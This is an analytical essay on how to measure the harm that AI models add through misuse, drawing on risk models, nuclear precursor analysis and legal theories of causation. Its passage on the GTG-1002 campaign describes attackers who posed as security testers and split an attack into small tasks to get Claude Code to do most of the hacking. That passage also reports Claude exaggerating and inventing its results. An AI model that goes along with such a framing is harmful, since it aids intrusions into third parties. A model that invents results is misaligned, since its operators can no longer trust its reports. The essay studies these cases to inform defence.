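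That label needs care, since Anthropic applied it to help with "data analysis, study ideation and design". Designing a study is a central part of research, although a weak model may do it too poorly to help an expert much. Anthropic also relied on what it knew of the two models' abilities. To test this, specialists would have to compare the researcher's plans before and after Claude's suggestions. The estimate is also low partly because safeguards worked, since Anthropic expected that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

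### Risk models

Risk models can cover harms that are too rare to count or too dangerous to stage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst calculates the expected harm with AI and without it, then takes the difference. Suppose that without AI, an extortion gang makes 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. With a model, the gang makes 300 attempts and 4% succeed, so the expected harm is $600,000. The model has added $500,000 a year, even though the gang uses no new technique and takes no more from each victim.

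Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this approach into a six-step method:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate those factors for a world with little or no use of AI.
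4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which gives a range for the total harm.

In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of them, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios.

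In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. One reason given was that AI tools of the time might mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall may be an artefact, because the estimates without AI included a small chance of very large losses, while those with AI often had a narrower range. Leaving out the extreme losses lowers the average even if the most likely outcome stays the same.

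The nine models compare a world in which attackers barely use AI with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it, unhindered by safeguards. They therefore estimate what AI as a whole adds. To estimate what one developer's AI adds, an analyst would also have to model what attackers would do with other developers' AI.

The estimate of added harm also depends on the starting total, which is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% increase could therefore mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The other inputs to their cyber calculation are illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a defensible threshold.

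### From a ratio to a share of the harm

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to express how much of a disease is due to an exposure such as smoking, and the same formula works for misuse. Let R₁ be the rate of harm with the model and R₀ the rate without it. The model accounts for R₁ − R₀, and dividing by R₁ gives its share of the harm that occurs when people use the model. If RR is the ratio R₁/R₀, then:

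attributable fraction = (R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR

The extortion gang's expected harm rose from $100,000 to $600,000, so RR is 6 and the fraction is 5/6, or 83%. For the scam that took $200,000 instead of $150,000, RR is 1.33 and the fraction is 25%. The fraction exceeds one half only when the model more than doubles the harm.

Under some conditions, the fraction is also a probability of causation, the chance that a particular harmful event would not have happened without the model. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a laboratory task and 100 would succeed without a chatbot. Using the pooled estimate of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues, 142 would succeed with one. The chance that a randomly chosen person among those 142 needed the chatbot is 42/142, or about 30%.

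This is right only if the people with and without the chatbot are otherwise alike. In a trial, random assignment makes the two groups similar. Outside a trial, people who choose to use a chatbot may be more determined or more capable than those who don't, and if so, they would have succeeded more often even without it.

The 30% figure also assumes that the chatbot never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. If it does, 30% is only a minimum. In the extreme case, the chatbot misleads all 100 people who would have succeeded alone and enables 142 others. The totals are the same, but every success depended on the chatbot. In practice, chatbots probably mislead some people, since those in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task.

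The person must also be typical of the group. The 30% estimate comes from beginners, so it doesn't apply to a trained virologist. Finally, both counts must cover the same period. A chatbot that only helps people finish sooner will account for many successes in the first month but perhaps none over ten years, because by then everyone would have finished without it.

Even if all these conditions hold, the result is only as precise as the ratio. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 corresponds to fractions from −35% to 62%. A negative fraction, which can't be a probability, means the chatbot reduced the number of successes.

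### The choice of baseline

An incident can look almost entirely due to a model or hardly due to it at all, depending on what the attacker would have done without the model. In the table, the extortion gang is expected to do $600,000 of harm a year with the model, and each successful extortion costs the victim $50,000. The figures for the alternatives are invented.

| What the gang would have had instead | Attempts and success rate | Expected harm | Added by the model | Attributable fraction |
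|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 at 2% | $100,000 | $500,000 | 83% |
| The best models of 2023 | 150 at 2% | $150,000 | $450,000 | 75% |
| The best rival model today | 250 at 4% | $500,000 | $100,000 | 17% |

Developers have used versions of all three. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind used a world "without generative AI" as the comparison in its cyber threshold of September 2025, while OpenAI used the idea of marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour in its framework of April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a comparison.

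The argument from control favours comparing a model with its best rival, because that comparison comes closest to showing what would change if one developer withheld its model. The rival must be one the actor could use. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a platform serving virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for the requests that Claude would refuse, so an alternative was clearly available for those requests. Claude had also written much of the code that redirected them, and an analyst would have to count that contribution separately.

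Comparing each model only with its best rival can hide a large change. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each increases expected harm by 20% over the one before. The attributable fraction for each is 17%, which may look tolerable, but together they multiply expected harm by 6.2. If two developers release equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its model added nothing. Some people reject the marginal standard on moral grounds for this reason, but this is also a measurement problem. A fixed baseline such as 2023 keeps the total increase visible, although it doesn't show what one developer could prevent by acting alone.

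A developer could report both figures. For the gang, it would say that AI progress since 2023 had added $450,000 a year, and that withholding its own model would prevent $100,000 of that. Both statements can be true, but the larger figure matters more to a government considering rules for every developer, and the smaller one to a company deciding what to do on its own.

### Expert guesses and novice volunteers

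Risk models depend heavily on expert judgement, and the laboratory trial is a rare check on it. Before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25 and an attributable fraction of 56%. The observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate from the more sensitive statistical model was 1.32 for the same tasks, which gives a fraction of 24%, with wide uncertainty. The forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without a chatbot.

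Errors of this size matter more when an analyst multiplies several estimates together. If experts overstate each of the four factors in a risk model by 50%, the result is about five times what it should be. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, possibly because they had overlooked the figure without AI. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five expert personas.

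In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts predicted increases in total harm that could be more than ten times those predicted by the simulated experts. Most of the disagreement was about quantities, such as the number of attackers, rather than probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the size of this gap supports that advice. The models are more useful for showing which inputs matter and where experts disagree.

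Trials are weak in a different way, because their volunteers may not resemble the people who misuse AI. The scientists in Anthropic's biological cases were working researchers, while most of the trial participants were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from chatbots because they can spot mistakes and ask better questions. But experts also need less help. In the cyber models, AI did not consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

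A ratio can also be misleading when the groups start from very different levels. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 7.1%, a ratio of 1.42, and skilled people's from 60% to 66%, a ratio of 1.1. The skilled group's ratio could never exceed 1.67, because its success rate starts at 60%. Yet the model adds about two successes per 100 novices and six per 100 skilled people. An estimate of harm depends more on the number of extra successes than on the ratio, and also on how many people in each group are likely to try.

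The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It cannot give the same assurance about its current models.

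## The view that an incident matters as a warning

Severe harm is rare, so waiting for it before judging a danger means ignoring most of the evidence. Some people therefore judge an incident by what it reveals about harm that hasn't happened yet. They look for precursors, which are events that caused little harm but involved some of the steps that lead to severe harm.

If a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, there is a 99% chance. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely help an analyst tell the two risks apart, although one is ten times the other. Even if the yearly chance were 26%, about one decade in twenty would pass without a disaster. Precursors are far more common than disasters, so an analyst can learn from them much sooner.

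Ignoring warning incidents can lead to serious harm. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the event in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The event did not damage the reactor core, so someone who judged it by its outcome would have had little reason to study it. In March 1979, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted.

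### Precursor analysis

The NRC set up its precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program's analysts take actual events and calculate the chance that each would have led to core damage.

Plant operators have to report safety events to the NRC. A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For a full analysis, an analyst starts with a risk model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core and a probability for each failure. The analyst enters the failures that occurred as certainties, leaves the remaining equipment at its usual chance of failing, and recalculates the probability of core damage.

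Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and the crew can't restore power in time in one such case out of ten, the event had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability. When equipment is out of action but nothing happens to start an accident, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

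The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives three cutoffs:

| Label | Probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

The lowest cutoff can be higher for events such as reactor shutdowns, so that routine ones don't count. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

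The highest probability of core damage in the NRC's list is for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They kept the reactor cool with other pumps. Nobody had tested this substitute equipment as thoroughly as safety equipment, and a single mistake could have used up the little time the workers had, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. The core was undamaged, but in 1982 the NRC put the conditional probability of damage at 39%, 390 times the cutoff for a significant precursor.

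The NRC's figures also allow a rough check of the method. Its list contains 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, not counting Three Mile Island, and their estimated probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.96. That implies about one expected accident, and there was one. This is weak confirmation, because the NRC didn't publish its first major set of results until 1982, after the accident, and two events supply most of the total: Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, which was given a probability of 30%. Still, the match is some evidence that the danger was visible in events that had damaged no cores.

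A decline in precursors can also be reassuring. The NRC documented 138 of them in one decade, but the most recent significant one dates from 2002. The decline since the 1970s is evidence that American reactors have become safer, which would be hard to establish from accidents alone.

### Downward counterfactuals

Precursor analysis requires a detailed model of the system, which few industries have. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, has promoted a method that can start without one. *Reimagining history* (2017), which he co-wrote for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, encourages insurers to ask how past events could have turned out worse. Psychologists call these thoughts downward counterfactuals. People more often have upward ones, about how a loss could have been smaller.

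The Lloyd's report includes the case of an Air Canada flight that approached San Francisco airport on 7 July 2017, heading for a taxiway where four fully loaded planes were waiting. Air traffic control ordered the pilot to abort the landing when the plane was 30 metres above the ground. If the pilot had pulled up five seconds later, the plane would have hit one of those on the taxiway, which could have been the worst aviation disaster in history. A record of insured losses would not include this near miss. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017), Woo argues that history is only one version of what might have happened, although actuaries treat it as fixed.

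A later paper by Woo, *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, turns the idea into a procedure. The analyst starts with a real event and thinks of a change that would have made the loss somewhat larger, perhaps by 10%, then keeps looking for changes that would have made it larger still until no plausible ones remain. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person suggesting a change in turn, because people differ in how well they imagine disasters. A change can also remove something that helped. After the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, for example, the government called in the army, and the rescue would have gone far worse without it. In an AI case, an analyst might suppose that the developer had not detected the accounts.

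Woo's best-known example starts with EgyptAir flight 990, which a pilot deliberately crashed into the Atlantic after it left New York in October 1999. The crash would have been worse near the coast, where it could have killed people in boats, worse again in a populated part of the city, and worse still if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. Osama bin Laden reportedly had much the same idea when he heard about the crash, less than two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

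The example shows that an analyst could have reached the scenario in a few steps, but the example was chosen with hindsight. The same crash could have started thousands of other chains of events that led to nothing. The search is good at finding possibilities that a list of past losses leaves out, but it needs a separate estimate of how likely they are.

### The AI Risk Enablement Score

The nearest equivalent for AI misuse is a score that Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied it to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Each account's score is the sum of three components:

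| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's malicious intent is, how skilled they are, and how they evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how much the interface lets the actor automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues give two cases where this would hide something important. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce a self-spreading exploit, with no malicious intent. Or a criminal might build working malware that has no known victim yet. If the criminal's case scored 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact, adding the scores would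 give 60, well above the study's average of 46.8, while multiplying them would give zero.

Adding has the disadvantage that the total has no unit, so a score of 80 does not mean twice the danger of a score of 40. Conditional probabilities do allow such comparisons, since 1 in 100 is ten times as high as 1 in 1,000. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

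The NRC also multiplies but avoids the problem of zeros. When a safety system works during an event, NRC analysts use the probability that it would have failed, rather than zero. Likewise, an analyst could replace "no known victim" with an estimated 10% chance that the malware would have reached one. The product would then be small but not zero. Anthropic's score is still useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, which is what Guru and colleagues designed it for.

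The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues also found that more actors were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. The strongest marker of a high score was using Claude for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others. Of the 832 actors, 54 did so, and their average score was 56.4.

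### The campaign that scored 100

One actor in the study received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

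The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, mainly to review the findings and approve the attack. But Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims.

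The group used 30 techniques from the MITRE catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk actors used more, so the number alone would not have distinguished it. Guru and colleagues attribute its high score to the way it had Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out. The score of 100 is the sum of the three maximums, so the campaign received the maximum for impact even though most of its intrusions failed, and it could not have scored higher by breaking into all 30 organisations.

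Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A government can hire ten hackers, so Claude may have added little to the harm in this case, and the campaign matters more as a warning about groups that can't hire that many.

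Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that the campaign's techniques would spread. In September 2026, it reported that every class of actor it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was now using the same operating model, and that free software reproduced much of the framework. This supports treating the campaign as a warning. However, Anthropic judged whether its own prediction had come true, using cases it had selected as the most notable.

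Outside experts criticised the original report for leaving out details. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no technical indicators for other defenders to use. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often humans had to step in. These are serious gaps in a warning, because nobody can judge how close the hackers came to an automated attack without knowing how often the automation failed.

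Other critics doubted that the campaign was impressive. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked how useful so much automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether traditional methods would have done better. The computer scientist Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also noted the low success rate but thought it would be foolish to assume that AI hacking would stay that weak. On the warning view, he is right, because a low success rate limits the harm a campaign did but doesn't show what a better model could do with the same framework.

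Beaumont also pointed out that the hackers used standard tools that defenders already know how to detect, so detection was still a barrier. One of Anthropic's 2026 cases suggests that this barrier is weakening. A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic's evidence links to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents monitor whether security products recognised the operation's malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

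### Anthropic's biology cases

A warning can also concern what people are trying to do, before there is any sign that they could succeed. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help either medicine or biological weapons. In one, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. In a third, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national program told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

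Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that research groups associated with "state actors of concern" want to use its models and routinely evade its controls to do so, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution.

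The evidence of interest is strong, but the evasion is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in the countries concerned, so any scientist there who wants to use Claude, even to work on a vaccine, has to get around the block. Hiding what a toxin is looks more suspicious. So does sending refused requests to a more permissive model, although a scientist frustrated by an overcautious filter might do that too. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

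An NRC-style calculation for these cases would need the chance that a group intended to build a weapon, then the chance that its experiments would work, and then the chances of production and release. Anthropic has evidence on the planning but very little on the rest, so its cautious interpretation is reasonable. The cases justify watching such research more closely, but they can't support an estimate of how likely an attack is.

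### The objection that anything can be imagined worse

To judge whether an incident is a serious warning, an analyst must estimate the probability of each remaining step between the incident and the feared disaster, then multiply those probabilities. Describing a possible disaster is not enough, because someone with enough imagination can do that for any incident, even a phishing email. Every incident would then count as a serious warning, and the label would be useless.

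Suppose a developer finds that a criminal has used its model to write working ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The criminal hasn't attacked anyone. The severe outcome is a death caused by an attack on a hospital. The table gives an estimate of how likely such a death would have been if nobody had intervened.

| Remaining step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
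|---|---|---|
| The criminal attacks a hospital | 20% | 20% |
| The attack gets into the network | 15% | 3% |
| It shuts down systems needed for care | 20% | 0.6% |
| A patient dies as a result | 5% | 0.03% |

The chance of a death is therefore 0.03%. Suppose the developer catches a criminal who is already inside a hospital's network. Only the last two steps remain, so the chance of a death is 20% × 5%, or 1%. Neither criminal has hurt a patient, but the second incident is about 33 times as serious a warning.

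The same arithmetic limits how much imagined disasters add to the expected harm. Each new step in a scenario can make it more frightening but reduce its contribution. For example, someone might add that the ransomware could spread from the first hospital to every other hospital in the country. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the wider disaster would have to do 1,000 times as much harm as the attack on one hospital to add as much to the expected harm.

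The 15% in the table is close to the success rate of GTG-1002, if "a handful" of roughly 30 targets means four or five, but an ordinary criminal might do worse than a state-sponsored group. The other figures are invented, and errors in them compound. The NRC can draw on decades of records of how often pumps and generators fail, while an analyst of AI misuse usually has to rely on experts' estimates.

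*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about risk models for nine cyberattack scenarios, explains how analysts can divide an attack's chance of success into steps taken from the MITRE catalogue. A commenter objected that security experts would probably give better answers if asked directly about the final outcome. That may be true, especially when the experts know more about a model than its test scores. But a single answer wouldn't show which step was keeping the risk low, or what would happen if a better model made that step easy.

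The experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which the table leaves out because it covers a single criminal. To estimate the danger to the public, an analyst would also need to know how many others had reached the same point without being caught.

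## The view that harm counts even if it would have happened anyway

A developer whose model helped a scammer can often say truthfully that the scammer would otherwise have used a rival's model. Under the marginal standard, this makes the incident less important, and if the rival's model is just as good, the incident hardly matters. Some people consider this a bad excuse because the developer's product still helped to take someone's savings, whether or not another product could have done the same. Their best argument is that the marginal standard's definition of harm fails when several things could have caused the same loss, as often happens in a market with many similar models.

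### The standard definition and where it fails

Philosophers usually define an event as harming a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson call this the most widely accepted definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). It works well in ordinary cases. For example, a pickpocket who takes $100 harms the victim because she would otherwise have had $100 more. Model contribution applies the same test to a developer's decision to give an actor access.

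The definition seems to give the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, describe a case in which X shoots Z dead and Y then shoots the body. If X had not fired, Y's shot would have killed Z. Z would have been no better off without X's shot, so by the definition X did Z no harm. In another of their cases, X and Y fire at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Z would still have died if only one of them had fired, so the definition implies that neither harmed Z.

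Suppose a scammer uses Model A to write to a victim in her own language and takes $10,000. Without Model A, the scammer would have used Model B and taken the same amount. If harm counts only when it would not have happened anyway, A's developer did no harm. The same would be true of B's developer if the scammer had chosen B. With five equivalent models on the market, no developer would count as having harmed this victim, whichever model the scammer picked.

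The scammer might also have both models translate every message to guard against errors, even though either translation would have been good enough. Removing either model alone would change nothing, so each model's contribution is $0. But if the scammer could not have written to the victim without a model, the two together account for the whole $10,000.

The definition can even count a harm as a benefit. Carlson and colleagues discuss an angry man who chokes a philosopher but would have dismembered him without anger-management training. By the definition, the choking did the philosopher no harm. Likewise, the model in the earlier example that helped to get the scammers caught had a contribution of minus $60,000, but few of their victims would agree that it had helped them.

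Some philosophers keep the definition but apply it to groups of events. Z would have lived if neither X nor Y had fired, so the two shots together harmed Z. One version counts only the smallest group whose absence would have saved Z, which excludes irrelevant events such as a blackbird singing nearby. Carlson and colleagues object that such a group can still include an event that hurt nobody, such as Y's shot into a dead body. In the scam, the group would include the availability of Model B, which the scammer never opened. Carlson and colleagues conclude that no purely counterfactual definition can capture what it means to affect someone's well-being for the worse.

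The London School of Economics' *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reports a more general objection from Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student there. He argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that she would not have been. A scammer without Model A might have used B, hired a translator or given up, and there may be no fact about which. An analyst can still work with probabilities. If there was a 40% chance of the scammer giving up and a 60% chance of taking the same sum by other means, A's expected contribution was $4,000. But that figure is an average over possibilities and doesn't establish whether A made this victim worse off.

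### Two formal repairs

A causal model consists of variables and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. To find out what would have happened if one thing had been different, the analyst overrides its equation and recalculates the rest. The scam needs only three variables. This time, suppose Model B is slightly worse than Model A:

- A is 1 if the developer of Model A gives the scammer access, and 0 if not.
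- B is 1 if the scammer uses Model B, which happens only without access to A, so B = 1 − A.
- The victim's loss is $10,000 if A = 1, $9,000 if only B = 1, and $0 if both are 0.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action that the analyst chooses. When the outcome under the default is certain, their formula is:

harm = max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

When it is uncertain what would have happened otherwise, the analyst averages the harm over the possible outcomes, using what the actual outcome reveals about the person. Outcomes in which the person benefits count as zero harm, so benefits don't cancel out harms. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have an 80% survival rate, but only the second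 kills patients who would have lived untreated. They make up 10% of all patients, because half of those the treatment kills would have recovered on their own.

Misuse of a model can change who is harmed without changing the total harm. Suppose a model lets a gang switch from English-speaking victims to Indonesian-speaking ones, and the gang takes $100,000 either way. Total losses don't change, so the model's contribution to them is zero. But the Indonesian speakers lose $100,000 that the English speakers would otherwise have lost.

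For backup causes, Richens and colleagues distinguish total harm from direct harm. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. To calculate the total harm, the analyst lets Eve react to Alice's absence, so Bob loses his clubs anyway and the harm is zero. To calculate the direct harm, the analyst keeps Eve doing what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. In the scam, the answer depends on which comparison the analyst makes:

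| What the developer of Model A does in the comparison | Victim's loss in the comparison | Harm done by the developer's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives access, as it actually did | $10,000 | $0 |
| Refuses access, and the scammer switches to Model B | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Gives access but catches the scam after $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Refuses access, with Model B kept unused | $0 | $10,000 |

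The actual scam is the same in each row. Richens and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, because people's judgements about harm also vary with the default. They contrast a doctor who fails to give a patient the standard treatment with a bystander who does nothing. The doctor's natural default is to treat the patient, so the doctor did harm, while the bystander only failed to help. But this freedom means that, before calculating the harm, an analyst has to decide what the developer owed the public. Someone who thinks every developer should monitor for fraud will choose the $6,000 row, and the formula can't show that they are wrong.

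Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a different idea of causation, in which an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. The event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some other facts stayed as they actually were. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If the analyst removes the heart attack but holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the scammer never used Model B. If the analyst holds B at 0 and removes A, the victim keeps the money, so access to A caused the loss.

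They also require that the outcome leave the person below a default level of well-being, which depends on what she could reasonably expect. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. A scam victim can presumably expect to keep her savings, so Model A harmed her. An analyst who considered being scammed normal would conclude that Model A did not harm her.

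Beckers and colleagues distinguish "strict" harm from other harm, which fits a common defence of cautious developers. In their example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, who would otherwise have hit a stationary car and been hurt worse. They call this harm but not "strict" harm, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Suppose that Model B had no monitoring and the scammer would have used it to take $12,000. Model A's developer would then have harmed the victim, but it could argue that refusing the scammer access would have left her worse off.

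The two groups disagree about how much to rely on facts held fixed. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer could attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts it, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the analyst assumes that the first would have held fire, as he actually did, a rescue would have worked, so under the rival definition the officer is to blame for a death he could not have prevented. This is a good objection to relying on facts held fixed. It also applies to the $10,000 row in the table, since A's developer had no way to keep the scammer from using B.

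Neither repair settles how much harm each developer caused when the scammer uses both models at once. Holding B at its actual value now keeps it in use, so removing A changes nothing and A's developer does no direct harm. Under the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, the two models together caused the loss, and each was part of the cause. That is closer to what most people would say, but it doesn't determine how to divide the $10,000 between the developers.

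### Small additions that become large

Another problem with the excuse is that every developer can use it, and small additions to risk add up, as in the earlier example of ten successive models. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger points out that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. Limiting the size of each addition doesn't solve the problem, because a company can make the same progress in smaller steps that each stay under the limit.

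The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it. Developers also have limited reason to stop because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, they bear only some of the potential consequences of the risks.

Marginal figures can also add up to far less than the total. Suppose a criminal has an 80% chance of getting each of three models to help with a crime, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one will help is 99.2%. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls to 96%, so each model seems to add only 3.2 percentage points. The three figures sum to 9.6 points, less than a tenth of the risk the models add jointly, so most of that risk is not attributed to any developer.

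Krueger also compares AI development to a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Another laboratory being just as careless would not make this acceptable. The marginal standard leads to the same conclusion, because two such laboratories have a 1.99% monthly chance of starting at least one pandemic, so the second adds almost its full 1%. The comparison is a good argument against developers whose risks add up in this way, such as the risk of losing control of their own systems. It is a weaker argument about misuse, where people can use one model in place of another.

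### But-for causation and material contribution

Courts have long dealt with similar problems, and they usually ask whether the damage would have happened but for the defendant's fault. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a man went to a hospital after drinking tea containing arsenic. The doctor on duty did not examine him, and he died a few hours later. The hospital had been negligent, but his widow's claim failed because he would have died even with proper care.

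Courts relax the test when it would let too many defendants escape liability. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease after inhaling silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, because that dust had materially contributed to the disease. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed a man's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, and the court held the railway liable for the whole loss.

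A court that applied this reasoning to the scam could find that Model A contributed to the loss even though Model B was available. If the scammer had used both models, the court could hold both developers responsible. The contribution must be more than trivial, however. The scam centre that used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places probably got too little help from it for victims to rely on this test.

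Negligence requires that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, as well as caused damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts judge care by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common. A developer with weak monitoring therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals' monitoring is equally weak. In effect, the law's default action is what a reasonably careful developer would have done. In the table, that developer could well be the one that catches the scam after $4,000.

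### Blame and priority

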